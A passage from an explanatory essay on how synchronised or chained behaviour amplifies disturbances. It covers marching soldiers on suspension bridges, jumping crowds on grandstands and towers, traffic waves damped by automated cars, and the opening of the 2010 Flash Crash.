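| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 60 | 600 | 77 | 60 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| 483 | 4,830 | 220 | 483 |

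For one man, the balance shift is a tenth of the push from his step. If each balance shift counts as one unit, breaking step would cut the push from the steps of the 483 men at Angers from 4,830 units to 220, but the balance shifts would stay at 483 and become the larger effect. Men make these shifts only when the deck moves, so an order to break step is most useful before the motion begins. At Broughton, the marching itself started the motion, and breaking step early would probably have prevented it. At Angers, the wind had started the motion before the battalion arrived.

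The inquiry's view was that the men's balancing made the Angers deck swing more. This fits the survivors' accounts, but nobody measured the deck's rhythm, so the balancing may instead have steadied it. The Spectator reported four days after the accident that the men had felt one side sinking and rushed to the other, and that their weight then snapped the chains. In that version too, many people responded to the same deck at once, but part of the bridge had already given way.

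### The crowd's share and the iron's

Structurae also lists overloading as a cause at Angers, which is doubtful if it means weight alone. The French government's standard test at the time was a dead load of 200 kilograms per square metre, or about 147 tonnes on a deck 102 metres long and 7.2 metres wide. The Musée du Génie says the bridge passed its acceptance tests but doesn't give the load used. At 90 kilograms each with their equipment, 483 soldiers weighed about 43 tonnes, less than a third of the standard load.

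But the bridge had passed those tests when its cables were new. Builders had walled the ends of the cables into the masonry and packed them with lime to keep out rust. Water got in anyway, and for twelve years nobody could see the damage. Like the tests, the hussars' safe crossing showed only that the cables could bear a particular load, moving as it did, on that day.

The soldiers' effect is clearest at Broughton, where sixty men standing still would have added little to the load, and the bridge broke as they stepped together. But the bolt was badly undersized and probably badly made. With a bolt of the size Drewry recommended, the bridge would probably have bounced without breaking. At Angers, the soldiers' effect is much harder to estimate because the storm started the bridge swinging and rust had weakened the cables. The soldiers probably added to the swinging, but the evidence doesn't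 show whether the cables would have survived the storm without them.

In response, French drill regulations stated more explicitly that troops must stop marching in cadence before they reached a bridge. After several accidents involving hidden rust, French engineers also began to leave anchor cables uncovered so that inspectors could examine their whole length.

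## Jumping crowds on grandstands and floors

A crowd jumping to music, like a marching column, follows an external beat, so people can keep time without influencing each other. Engineers have measured the force such a crowd produces, starting with a single jumper.

### The load of one jumper

Someone jumping on the spot presses on the floor for part of each jump. The share of the cycle that the feet spend on the floor, called the *contact ratio*, is about a third in normal jumping. At two jumps a second, the feet are on the floor for a sixth of a second and in the air for a third of a second, which is long enough for the jumper to rise about 14 centimetres.

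While the feet are down, the force rises smoothly from zero to a peak and falls back again, roughly in the shape of half a sine wave. Averaged over the whole cycle, it must equal the person's weight, so a shorter contact needs a higher peak:

peak force = body weight × π ÷ (2 × contact ratio).

The peak load is 3.1 times body weight with a contact ratio of a half and 4.7 times with a third. Bronkhorst, Weijs and colleagues (2025) use the same model and get a similar figure of 4.8 for one person in *Belasting door springende mensen op tribunes*, a Dutch review of the loads that jumping crowds put on grandstands.

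A regular series of such pulses is equivalent to a steady load of one body weight plus a set of smooth waves, called Fourier components, at one, two and three times the jumping rate and so on. For a contact ratio of a third, the first three waves have amplitudes of 1.8, 1.29 and 0.67 times body weight. Someone who jumps twice a second therefore pushes the floor at 2, 4 and 6 hertz, and can make it resonate if its natural frequency is near any of these.

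### Sixty-four people and a beat

In 1997 and 2001, Britain's Building Research Establishment (BRE) had groups of students jump to a musical beat on two floors at its Cardington laboratory. The groups doubled in size from one person to 64, the most that the engineers thought safe. BRE's *Loads generated by jumping crowds* describes how they worked back from the floor's movement to the first three components of the load. The fitted laws, in body weights per person for a group of p people, were

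first component = 1.61 × p^(−0.082),

second component = 0.94 × p^(−0.24),

third component = 0.44 × p^(−0.31).

For 64 people, the first law gives 1.14 body weights each, or 73 for the group. If they had jumped at random moments, the typical total would have been about 13 body weights (1.61 times the square root of 64).

| Part of the load | One person | 64 people at random moments | 64 people to a beat, from the fitted laws | 64 people in perfect time |
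|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the jumping rate | 1.61 | 13 | 73 | 103 |
| At twice the rate | 0.94 | 7.5 | 22 | 60 |
| At three times the rate | 0.44 | 3.5 | 8 | 28 |

The loads in the table are in body weights and are in addition to the 64 body weights that the group would exert standing still. Testing one jumper would give the first column accurately, but it wouldn't show whether 64 such people produce a load of 13 or 73 body weights.

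Poor timing weakens the higher-frequency components of the crowd's force more than the lower ones. An error of 45 milliseconds is 9 per cent of a cycle at 2 hertz but 27 per cent at 6 hertz. At 6 hertz, many people's pushes therefore partly cancel, even though the crowd looks well coordinated.

The researchers then simulated a crowd by adding together individual jumpers who did not affect one another. Each person's timing varied by about 3.7 per cent of a cycle from one jump to the next. A jumper who landed early or late used the next jump to get back to the beat. With this correction, and with some people consistently ahead of or behind the beat, the simulated groups behaved roughly like the real ones.

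With the correction removed, the load per person fell steeply as the group grew, much more than in the tests. Without it, small timing errors accumulate. After 50 jumps, or 25 seconds at two jumps a second, a typical person would have drifted by about a quarter of a cycle (3.7 per cent times the square root of 50), even though everyone was still trying to jump at the same rate. To stay together, people need a repeated signal that lets them notice when they are late, as well as a shared tempo.

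The fitted laws can't be extended to a whole stadium. In simulations of up to 8,192 people, the first component stopped falling and settled at about 1.4 body weights per person. That figure may be too high, since the fitted law already gives only 1.14 for 64 people. But *Determination of the dynamic load factors for crowd jumping* supports the levelling off. It tracked 48 jumpers with motion-capture cameras and found that the loss from imperfect timing tends to a constant in larger crowds. Once the loss is constant, doubling the crowd doubles the load. The speed of sound is one limit on this scaling, because someone 85 metres further from the loudspeakers hears the beat a quarter of a second later, which is half a cycle at two jumps a second.

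Chants can coordinate a crowd's jumping, as music can. *Beast Quake (Taylor's Version)*, an analysis of seismic recordings of crowds, cites measurements at American football games. Uncoordinated celebration shook the ground over a broad range of frequencies, while the same crowd jumping to a chant produced a narrow signal at the chant's rhythm. People also copy each other. McDonald (2015), in a thesis on jumping and bobbing, notes that crowds often synchronise among themselves, so the simulation's independent jumpers are a simplification.

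### An exercise class in a 39-storey building

At about 10 a.m. on 5 July 2011, the TechnoMart tower in Seoul shook up and down for 10 to 15 minutes, and evacuating the upper floors took a long time (Chung, Park and Woo, 2016, *Vertical Shaking Accident and Cause Investigation of 39-story Office Building*). Inspectors carried out an emergency inspection and judged the structure safe but did not explain the shaking, and the press speculated about sinking foundations and wind.

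Suspicion later fell on a fitness centre on the 12th floor, where a class had been doing Tae Bo, a mixture of boxing and taekwondo set to music. Two weeks after the shaking, investigators had a class repeat the exercise and took measurements. RTÉ's *Gym workout caused Korean building to shake* reports that the class worked out to Snap's song "The Power" and that the building shook similarly. According to The Register's *Boxing boomers bounced building in Seoul* (2011), the vibration on the 38th floor was ten times the normal level, while lower floors were unaffected. Press reports collected in Improbable Research's *Resonance* (2011) differ on whether the class had 17 or 23 people.

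Twenty people jumping as hard and as closely in time as the Cardington students would produce a first component of about 25 body weights, or less than two tonnes. Punching and kicking to music is presumably gentler. Such a small force could shake a tower because of resonance. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Global vertical mode vibrations due to human group rhythmic movement*, found that the class's rhythm matched the whole building's natural up-and-down motion at 2.7 hertz. They calculated that a tuned mass damper, a heavy weight on springs that moves against the building, would greatly reduce the response.

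The re-enactment is strong evidence because it reproduced the effect with little besides the suspected cause. The investigators also tested whether the building's "4D" cinema could be the cause. *Field Measurements for Identification of the Vibration Accident Cause* (2013) describes measurements taken while the cinema was running as well as during group exercise.

Incidents like the one at TechnoMart have occurred in other buildings. Dotti's *A building moves with the music* describes a tall building that had stood for years without trouble until about 30 people began taking a step-aerobics class on an upper floor. Lifts stuck and office workers felt motion sickness. Installing a floating floor, a concrete pad on vibration isolators, let the class continue without shaking the rest of the building. SBS Star reported that in 2022 investigators blamed repetitive group movement for tremors in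 another Seoul tower, Acro Seoul Forest.

### Two stadiums, two kinds of failure

In the summer of 1985, Bruce Springsteen gave two concerts at the Nya Ullevi stadium in Gothenburg, Sweden, before audiences of about 60,000. More than 25,000 people stood on the pitch, which lies on soft clay, and during the livelier songs the audience jumped to the beat at about 2.4 hertz. *Rock Music Induced Damage and Vibration at Nya Ullevi Stadium* (Bodare and Erlingsson, 1993) reports that the upper stands moved so violently that some people left their places. Books fell from shelves in buildings 400 metres away.

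Here the resonating medium was the ground. A layer of clay resting on rock sways most readily when its depth is a quarter, three quarters or five quarters of the length of the waves passing through it. Sideways waves travel through this clay at about 80 metres a second, so at 2.4 hertz each wave is 33 metres long. Three quarters of that is 25 metres, the depth of the clay under part of the pitch and the stands. In Bodare and Erlingsson's computer model, the sideways motion reached its full size after about 14 beats, or six seconds, of the more than 500 beats in a four-minute song.

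This explanation fits the frequencies, but the size of the motion is less certain. The model's peak speed of 22 millimetres a second corresponds to a movement of about 1.5 millimetres each way, whereas witnesses estimated that the ground moved by 2 to 20 centimetres. Frightened people may well have exaggerated, but someone also saw a crack between the ground and the foundations opening and closing by up to 20 millimetres, so the model may underestimate the motion.

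The damage was slight: a bent ceiling plate, a broken window frame and probably a broken waste pipe. The stadium still lost its rock concerts, which could bring in up to 20 million dollars each. Engineers installed columns of lime in the clay under the pitch, but these cut the vibration by only 15 to 20 per cent. Bodare and Erlingsson calculated that moving the stage to the other end would not have helped enough either. Earlier concerts with several thousand people had also caused vibrations, but nobody thought them serious enough to act on.

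On 17 October 2021, part of a stand at the Goffert stadium in Nijmegen, in the Netherlands, gave way while supporters of the visiting club Vitesse were jumping in unison in front of their players to celebrate a win. There were no reported injuries, according to the BBC's *Stand buckles at NEC Nijmegen's Stadion De Goffert after Vitesse victory*. Bronkhorst and colleagues say that the players were coordinating the jumping.

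Middelkoop (2021) reported the preliminary findings of the engineering firm that investigated the collapse in *Instorting tribune-element de Goffert*. Ninety-three people were on a single concrete element that formed the first three rows. They jumped at about 2 hertz, while the element's natural frequency was about 10 hertz, so resonance was not a main cause. The element was designed for 400 kilograms per square metre, and the supporters' weight alone was about that much. The firm later estimated that jumping had raised the load to the equivalent of roughly 900 kilograms per square metre.

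That estimate is plausible. The Cardington law, extrapolated slightly beyond the group sizes tested, gives a first component of 1.1 body weights each for 93 people, or 2.1 with their standing weight included. Bronkhorst and colleagues also list 33 bouts of jumping that engineers recorded at Dutch football matches, in which the load peaked at 1.4 to 2.6 times the crowd's weight. Supporters standing still would have reached 900 kilograms only at more than ten per square metre, and even at nine people are too compressed to breathe.

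Middelkoop concluded that the overload from the jumping and a design error together brought the element down. The designers had spread the steel reinforcement evenly across the element, although the front row carried much higher stresses than the third. The investigators also found dozens of old, repaired cracks and hundreds of unrepaired ones in the lowest elements around the stadium. The cracks were a visible sign of earlier heavy loads, whereas the Millennium Bridge had shown no such warning.

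### Frequency, event type and people who sit still

One way to protect a grandstand is to make it so stiff that no crowd can jump in time with it. British rules set the minimum natural frequency for vertical motion at 8.4 hertz. Bronkhorst and colleagues explain that this is three times 2.8 hertz, a cautious upper limit for the rate at which a group can jump together, so the first three components of the load fall below it. The Goffert element passed this test comfortably but still broke, because avoiding resonance does not make a stand strong enough to bear the jumping itself.

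Many large stands can't meet the limit at a reasonable cost. Cantilevered stands, whose upper tiers project without support at the front, typically have natural frequencies of 2.5 to 6.5 hertz, according to *Human structure interaction during rhythmic bobbing*, and crowds move at 1.5 to 3 hertz. For such stands, engineers in Britain use the Institution of Structural Engineers' *Dynamic performance requirements for permanent grandstands subject to crowd action* (2008). It sorts events into four scenarios, from sport with a partly filled stand to high-energy concerts, as Markowski explains in *From Taylor Swift to Manchester United*. Designers can either meet a frequency limit or use a computer model to predict how far the stand will move with people on it. They can also use the model to test crowd-management measures. Parkhouse and Ward's *Design charts for the assessment of grandstands subject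 to dynamic crowd action* gives the example of leaving rows of seats empty.

The model has to include the people who are not jumping, because they absorb motion. Ellis and Ji (1997), in *Human–structure interaction in vertical vibrations*, measured a stand at the Twickenham rugby ground before and during a match. One part of the stand had a single natural frequency of 7.3 hertz when empty. When it was full of seated spectators, it had two, at 5.4 and 7.9 hertz, and much more damping. The crowd behaved like a weight on soft springs, not like a dead load. In the laboratory, Ji raised both the frequency and the damping of a concrete beam by standing on it, but jumping on it changed neither. A person who starts jumping therefore adds to the load and also stops absorbing motion.

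At resonance, a stand's motion is proportional to the load divided by the damping. In an invented example, a stand has 2 units of damping of its own, and each of 100 spectators adds 0.1 units of damping while seated or 1 unit of load while jumping. With 50 people jumping, the damping is 7 and the motion is 50 ÷ 7, or about 7. With 90 jumping the motion is 30, and with all 100 it is 50. The last ten jumpers add nearly three times as much motion as the first fifty. Bronkhorst and colleagues cite research that found this pattern and warn that a few passive spectators can hide the danger of a stand until almost everyone jumps. They advise against simply counting on those spectators' damping in a safety calculation.

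Sorting events by type also depends on crowds behaving as expected. The Dutch design loads come from a 1989 report, which held that a motionless crowd loads a floor most heavily because people who move need more room. One of the studies behind it found that movement had less effect as groups grew from one person to four, but that study expressly excluded jumping. In 2000, British researchers still thought football crowds were unlikely to keep a rhythm without music. Since then, organised groups of fans known as ultras have brought drums and a leader with a loudspeaker, and large sections of a stand now regularly jump in unison. Work to revise the British guidance began in 2023, and Markowski lists rehearsed jumping among the subjects that need more research.

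For new stands where coordinated jumping is possible, Bronkhorst and colleagues propose raising the design load from the equivalent of 400 kilograms per square metre to about 700, or from 500 to 850 where there are no barriers to stop people crowding together. Controlling the signals that coordinate the jumping is cheaper. At concerts in the Feyenoord stadium in Rotterdam, staff are meant to monitor the vibration and turn down the bass or stop the video screens if it passes a set limit. At football matches the equivalent would be to restrain the drummers and the fan with the loudspeaker. Bronkhorst and colleagues recommend this only for existing stands that owners cannot practically strengthen.

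## Traffic jams without an obstacle, and how a few automated cars damp them

Each driver on a motorway responds mainly to the car in front, rather than to a shared signal like the beat that people in a grandstand jump to. Even so, a small change in speed can grow as it passes from car to car until, some distance back, the traffic stops. Drivers who get through such a jam find no accident or roadworks at the front.

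A review of traffic physics, *Statistical Physics of Vehicular Traffic and Some Related Systems*, describes aerial photographs of a multi-lane highway in which a jam forms, moves backwards and dissolves for no visible reason. Some traffic engineers objected that every jam has a bottleneck, and that nobody had looked hard enough for this one. A jam on a flat circular track would be a counterexample, because such a track has no bottleneck.

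### Cars on a circle

In 2008 the physicist Yuki Sugiyama and colleagues reported an experiment in which they asked 22 drivers to cruise at 30 km/h around a circle 230 metres in circumference. Nakayama, Fukui and colleagues (2009), in *Metastability in the formation of an experimental traffic jam*, report that the cars were evenly spaced at first and that a jam formed after about ten minutes. Several cars had to stop briefly. As each car left the front of the jam, another joined the back, so the jam moved around the circle in the opposite direction to the cars.

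An experiment at a single density cannot reveal a threshold, so many of the same researchers repeated it with different numbers of cars. In *Phase transition in traffic jam experiment on a circuit* (Tadaki, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2013), students drove between 10 and 40 identical cars around a 314-metre circle inside the Nagoya Dome, a baseball stadium, while a laser scanner at the centre tracked them. Traffic flowed freely with up to 25 cars, sometimes jammed with 28 or 30, and jammed with more than 30. The mixed results at 28 and 30 suggest that free flow can last for a while slightly above the threshold, just as a bridge can stay still for a while with too many people on it.

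Going from 25 cars to 28 reduces the road per car from 12.6 metres to 11.2. The critical density, the counterpart of a critical number of walkers, is therefore between about 80 and 90 cars per kilometre. The 2008 circle, at 96 per kilometre, was just above it. On a Japanese expressway where free traffic moves at 120 km/h, jams begin at about 25 cars per kilometre. Tadaki and colleagues consider the two figures consistent, because cars on the expressway travel three times as fast as cars on the circle and need about three times the space. *Taming Spontaneous Stop-and-Go Traffic Waves* (2025) adds some support from simulation. Its driving model, fitted to the 2008 data, closely reproduced the critical density on the larger circle, though the model's change from free to jammed flow was sharper than the real one.

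The threshold also depends on how people drive. On the first day in the dome, the drivers were extremely cautious, and their speeds did not become more uneven as the researchers added cars. Tadaki and colleagues left that day's main sessions out of their estimate, which is reasonable for finding the critical density of ordinary driving. But those sessions suggest that the same road can carry more cars smoothly if drivers respond to each other differently.

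### How a small dip grows

Suppose a line of cars is travelling at 20 metres per second when the first slows to 19. The second driver takes a second to react, and the gap shrinks by a metre. Slowing to 19 would stop the gap from shrinking, but to get the metre back, the second driver has to go slower than the car ahead, perhaps at 18.5 metres per second for two seconds. The third driver now sees a dip of 1.5 metres per second instead of 1, also reacts late, and slows by even more. Engineers call this growth of the slowdown from one vehicle to the next *string instability*.

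The physicist Masako Bando and colleagues captured it in 1995 with the *optimal velocity model*. Each driver has a preferred speed for any given gap and keeps correcting towards it:

dv/dt = a [V(h) − v].

Here v is the car's speed, h is the distance to the car ahead, V(h) is the driver's preferred speed at that distance, and a is the driver's sensitivity. If a is 1 per second, someone driving 2 metres per second faster than V(h) brakes at 2 metres per second squared. A larger a means a quicker correction, and 1/a is roughly the driver's response time.

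Even flow is stable if

V′(h) < a/2,

where V′(h) is the amount by which the preferred speed rises for each extra metre of distance. In words, drivers must correct their speed quickly compared with how strongly they react to distance. For a driver who keeps a fixed time gap to the car ahead, V′ is 1 divided by that time gap, so the condition becomes simpler: the time gap must be more than twice the response time. A driver who follows one second behind must respond within half a second.

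The condition comes from asking what one car does to a ripple in the speed of the car ahead. The model multiplies the size of a small ripple by a factor G at each car, where

G² = a²V′² ÷ [(aV′ − ω²)² + a²ω²],

and ω is 2π divided by the duration of one ripple. If V′ is greater than a/2, G is above 1 for slow enough ripples. With a and V′ both equal to 1 per second, for example, a ripple lasting about 12.6 seconds grows by 11 per cent at each car. If a is 3 instead, the same ripple shrinks by about 4 per cent at each car.

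Density affects stability through V′. On an almost empty road, a few more metres of space don't change anyone's speed, so V′ is close to zero. As traffic thickens, drivers start to adjust their speed to the distance, V′ rises, and at some density it exceeds a/2 and the flow becomes unstable. Bando's model also predicts that extremely dense traffic becomes stable again, because everyone crawls whatever the exact distance. The session with 40 cars in the dome did run evenly, but it took place on the cautious first day, so it is weak evidence for this prediction.

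In an example with rounder numbers, the first car in a line briefly slows by 1 km/h, and each follower slows by 10 per cent more than the car ahead. The last column shows what would happen if each follower slowed by 5 per cent less than the car ahead.

| Follower | Dip if each car adds 10 per cent (km/h) | Dip if each car removes 5 per cent (km/h) |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.1 | 0.95 |
| 2nd | 1.2 | 0.90 |
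| 10th | 2.6 | 0.60 |
| 30th | 17 | 0.21 |
| 50th | 117 | 0.08 |

If the line is travelling at 100 km/h, the 49th follower has to stop. A road test with one or two cars would not reveal the fault, since nobody in the second car would notice a dip of 1.2 km/h instead of 1. But the fault is already present in the first follower, and a tester could detect it by dividing that car's dip by the dip of the car ahead. The result, 1.1, is enough to calculate the rest of the table. The same measurement might be possible for one link in a chain of AI agents.

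### Comfortable alone, unstable in a line

Adaptive cruise control measures the distance and speed of the car ahead and adjusts the driver's own speed to keep a chosen gap. Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, tested seven 2018 models from two manufacturers, ranging from a compact hatchback to a full-size SUV. In each two-car test, a lead car changed speed on a fixed schedule while the test car followed with its cruise control on. The researchers recorded more than 1,200 miles of driving in all. They then fitted an extended version of the optimal velocity model to each car:

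dv/dt = k₁(s − η − Tv) + k₂(u − v),

where s is the gap, η is the gap at a standstill, T is the time gap that the system tries to keep, and u is the speed of the car ahead. The constant k₁ sets how strongly the car responds to an error in the gap, and k₂ how strongly it responds to a difference in speed. The researchers also allowed for a delay in the sensors.

All seven models amplified disturbances at both their shortest and longest following distances. Without the sensor delay, this equation is string stable only if k₁T² + 2k₂T is at least 2. With k₂ set to zero, this is Bando's condition again. Using the fitted values, the sum is between 0.3 and 0.9 across the 14 combinations of car and setting. The delay lowers it further, so none of the cars was close to stable.

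Gunter and colleagues then put seven identical cars in a line behind a lead car at 50 miles per hour, with their cruise control at its closest setting. The lead car slowed by 6 miles per hour. Each follower braked harder than the one before, and the last slowed by 25 miles per hour, at which point its cruise control switched off and returned control to the driver. The drop in speed grew by an average of about 23 per cent per car. The fitted model had predicted a final drop of 21 miles per hour, so the two-car tests had revealed the instability but understated it.

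The longer following distance usually slowed the growth. Gunter, Janssen and colleagues (2019), in *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data*, found that a 2015 luxury electric car was string unstable, but that a moderately long line of such cars could still damp some disturbances. This is possible because, according to the formula for G, an unstable car amplifies slow ripples but may shrink fast ones.

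The seven-model study did not compare cruise control with human drivers, and it included a caution that cruise control might still be better. *Human adaptive variability stabilises collective traffic dynamics* (Zhou, Jin and colleagues, 2026) makes that comparison, and the human drivers did better. In an experiment at Hefei, in China, 25 people drove in single file on a straight highway, and no stop-and-go wave formed in the run shown. A simulated line of cars with cruise control, using the settings that Gunter and colleagues had measured, developed six separate waves behind a similar leader. In four scenarios, the simulated cars used 2.7 to 5 times as much fuel as the human drivers.

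The size of that difference is hard to believe. Even in the calmest scenario, the typical acceleration in the simulation was 6.2 metres per second squared, close to emergency braking. Real cruise control would probably have switched off long before reaching that level, as it did in the test with eight cars. Zhou and colleagues say that their figures come from one calibrated system and do not predict how every cruise control would perform. The direction of the result is more credible, because it agrees with the tests on real cars.

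Human drivers damped disturbances at Hefei but made jams on the Japanese circles, probably because a driver in an open line can drop back and leave more room. On a circle, the total room is fixed, so anyone who takes more leaves less for the others. Zhou and colleagues found that people's largest gaps grew disproportionately above about 24 km/h, which gave them room to absorb a dip in speed gradually. In records from 22 production cars, cruise control instead kept a nearly constant time gap. Extra room is therefore a plausible explanation for the smooth human line, but the comparison does not separate its effect from those of other differences between people and machines.

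### One controlled car on a ring

If most drivers amplify a disturbance a little, one driver who strongly damps it can cancel their combined effect. Suppose 20 cars on a ring each enlarge a dip in speed by 10 per cent, so that together they multiply it by about 6.7. A twenty-first car that passes on less than about 15 per cent of any dip makes the dip smaller on every lap, even though the other 20 drive as before.

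Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017), in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, tested whether controlling one car's speed could damp a traffic wave. They used 21 or 22 cars on a 260-metre circular track at the University of Arizona. They told the drivers to behave as in rush-hour traffic and to catch up whenever a gap opened, so that nobody would smooth the traffic on purpose. A wave appeared within one to three minutes in every run. Once it had lasted at least 45 seconds, the researchers changed how a single car controlled its speed.

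They made that car travel at the average speed of the traffic. When the cars ahead accelerated away, it let a gap open, and when they slowed again, the gap closed before it had to brake. This gave the driver behind a steady car to follow. The first run used an automatic controller with a target speed supplied from outside. In the second, a trained human driver did the same job by watching the speedometer. In the third, the car estimated the average from its own speed over the previous 38 seconds, roughly one lap.

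| | Automatic, target speed supplied | Trained human driver | Automatic, own estimate of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation in speed (standard deviation, m/s) | 3.31 → 0.64 | 2.36 → 1.19 | 3.85 → 1.74 |
| Hard braking (events per vehicle per km) | 8.58 → 0.12 | 9.50 → 2.27 | 9.66 → 2.47 |
| Fuel (litres per 100 km) | 24.6 → 14.1 | 21.8 → 17.0 | 29.0 → 20.9 |
| Flow (vehicles per hour) | 1,827 → 2,085 | 1,828 → 2,008 | 1,755 → 1,711 |

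In the first run, variation in speed fell by 81 per cent, hard braking almost disappeared, and the group used 43 per cent less fuel. These figures somewhat overstate the benefit, because the table compares the traffic after the wave began with the best period under control, and there was only one run of each kind. But the waves came back when the researchers switched the control off in the first two runs, which is good evidence that the controlled car had been suppressing them.

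The human driver's success shows that the remedy is a way of driving that doesn't require automation, though it does require the right speed. In the first run, 7.5 metres per second worked best. When Stern and colleagues raised the target to 8, the controlled car repeatedly caught up with the traffic and had to slow down, and the wave returned. When they lowered the target back to 7.5, the wave faded again.

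### A hundred cars on Interstate 24

In November 2022, a group of universities called the CIRCLES Consortium tested the idea on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee. According to Vanderbilt University's *AI-powered cruise control system may pave the way to fuel efficiency*, the trial ran from 14 to 18 November with 100 specially equipped cars, in cooperation with Nissan and the state's transport department. The cars joined the morning rush hour on a road that carries more than 150,000 vehicles a day. *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023) describes almost 300 cameras on roadside poles, which recorded the surrounding traffic as well as the test cars.

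The cars used more than one control rule. *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) calls the whole system the MegaController. A central computer could suggest target speeds based on traffic further ahead, and a controller in each car combined the suggestion with the car's own sensor readings. Some controllers came from mathematical models of traffic. In *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening*, Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues (2024) developed others with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that one such controller, developed with recorded I-24 traffic, saved fuel even when few cars used it.

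*Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023) reports the most detailed result, from a test on 16 November of a Toyota RAV4 running a model-based controller in the third of four lanes. The researchers followed a single wave through the traffic and compared cars behind the RAV4 with cars ahead, which the RAV4 could not have influenced. The variance of speed was 19.6 m²/s² ahead of the RAV4 and 9.4 m²/s² within 400 metres behind it, 52 per cent lower. In a lane without a controlled car, the wave continued through the whole stretch.

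Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so this figure can't be compared directly with the 81 per cent from the ring. The standard deviation on the motorway fell by about 31 per cent, less than in any of the three ring runs. Stop-and-go driving reappeared about 600 metres behind the car, and over the full 1,400 metres behind it the variance was no lower than over the same distance ahead. Hayat and colleagues analysed only one car and one wave, so the size of the benefit could be quite different on another morning.

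In the wider trial, energy use fell by 15 to 20 per cent around the controlled cars, according to *Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing* (2025), brainai-pro.pages.dev's summary of a post by the Berkeley researchers. The motorway as a whole did not necessarily save that much. *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (2026) examines the larger question of how much smoothing could save, using more than 500,000 vehicle paths reconstructed from nine weeks of I-24 rush hours in 2024. Those mornings still had stop-and-go waves, as one would expect once the test cars had left.

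### The share of controlled cars needed

The usual estimate is that about one car in twenty must be automated to damp jams. Stern and colleagues used one automated car in a total of 21 or 22, and suggested that less than 5 per cent of traffic would be enough. Vanderbilt University's *CIRCLES*, the project's own page, says the I-24 trial demonstrated smoothing with approximately 5 per cent. Temple University's *Experiment on smart interstate may pave the way to better fuel efficiency* (2022) says that one equipped car could influence up to 20 around it, which is about the same share. However, Hayat and colleagues expected only 1 to 3 per cent of cars in the trial to be controlled, with 30 to 100 ordinary cars around each one.

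The share of controlled cars needed depends on how much other drivers amplify each dip in speed, so it is likely to differ between roads. If a controlled car passes on a tenth of each dip, it can offset 47 drivers who each amplify by 5 per cent, 24 who amplify by 10 per cent, or 12 who amplify by 20 per cent. The required shares are then about 2, 4 and 8 per cent. By this rough rule, traffic made up of the cars that Gunter and colleagues tested in a line would need one controlled car for every 11 of them.

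The RAV4's measured effect reached 600 metres behind it. If a congested lane holds 40 cars per kilometre, that distance contains 24 cars, which again suggests a share of about 4 per cent controlled cars. But each lane needs this share, and the controlled cars have to be spread out, because five in a row would leave a long stretch of traffic behind them with none.

### From the ring to the motorway

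A controlled car can damp waves more easily on a ring than on a motorway. Nobody can overtake it or leave, and the cars it has steadied eventually come round in front of it. *Energy and Flow Effects of Optimal Automated Driving in Mixed Traffic* (2020) criticises some ring experiments because a tight circle of cars that all affect each other can spread or damp disturbances unrealistically. On a motorway, new waves keep arriving from ahead, and steadying the cars behind does nothing to reduce them.

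Lane changes are probably the harder problem. The controlled car works by leaving a gap, but in a busy lane another driver may move into it and shorten it. On I-24, a close cut-in could also switch the controller off, and it could not restart below about 20 miles per hour. In slow traffic, the driver then had to follow its recommended speeds by hand. *Virtual Rings on Highways* (2022) proposes controllers that also respond to the cars behind, which might give those drivers less reason to overtake, but says that lane changes and overtaking still need extensive work.

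The right target speed is also harder to find on a highway than on the ring. On the ring, an observer could time the previous lap to find it, though an error of half a metre per second was enough to bring the wave back. On I-24, the controller had to estimate the speed traffic would have without the wave, either from the cars just ahead or from the central computer. It sometimes lost the radar signal from the car in front, so the researchers programmed it to speed up gradually until the signal returned. Otherwise, the car could have become a slow obstacle, settling at too low a speed and staying too far back for the radar to detect anything.

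## Flash crashes among trading algorithms

A fall in a market price reaches every trader at almost the same moment, unlike a slowdown on a motorway, which passes from one driver to the next. Programs do much of today's trading, and many of them respond within milliseconds. On 6 May 2010, US share indices were already down about 4 per cent when they fell another 5 to 6 per cent in four and a half minutes. They recovered most of the second drop within about twenty minutes. No news explained the fall, which became known as the Flash Crash.

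Two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published a joint report on the crash that September. *The Flash Crash* (2017), by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, examined every trade in the market where the crash began. The two accounts agree on most points, but they are not independent, because the regulators drew on an early version of the paper and all four researchers had worked for the CFTC.

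### The afternoon of 6 May 2010

The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Each contract was worth about $55,000 and traded only on one electronic exchange, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). Traders there leave orders to buy or sell at stated prices, which wait in a list called the order book. Someone who wants to sell at once trades with the highest waiting buy order. When the orders at that price run out, the price drops to that of the next-highest buy order.

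Worries about European debt had made markets nervous all day. At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, an American mutual fund company, later identified as Waddell & Reed, started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. The program was set to sell contracts equal to 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time.

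Many of the first buyers were intermediaries, who buy and sell all day and try to hold very little. Kirilenko and colleagues call the 16 most active ones high-frequency traders. On the three previous days, these 16 accounts made about a third of all trades by volume but never held more than about 4,000 contracts together. Nearly 200 slower intermediaries, or market makers, never held more than 1,500 together. The two groups' combined holdings stayed below 6,000 contracts, less than a tenth of the fund's order.

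The fast traders soon had to sell what they had bought, often to each other. According to the joint report, they traded more than 27,000 contracts in the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, about half of all trading, but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The regulators compared this to a game of hot potato.

By 2:45:28 the fund's program had sold about 35,000 contracts. Buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained in the book, under 1 per cent of the number that morning, and the price had dropped nearly 5 per cent in three and a half minutes. An automatic safeguard then stopped trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to rise, and by 3:08 it had nearly recovered.

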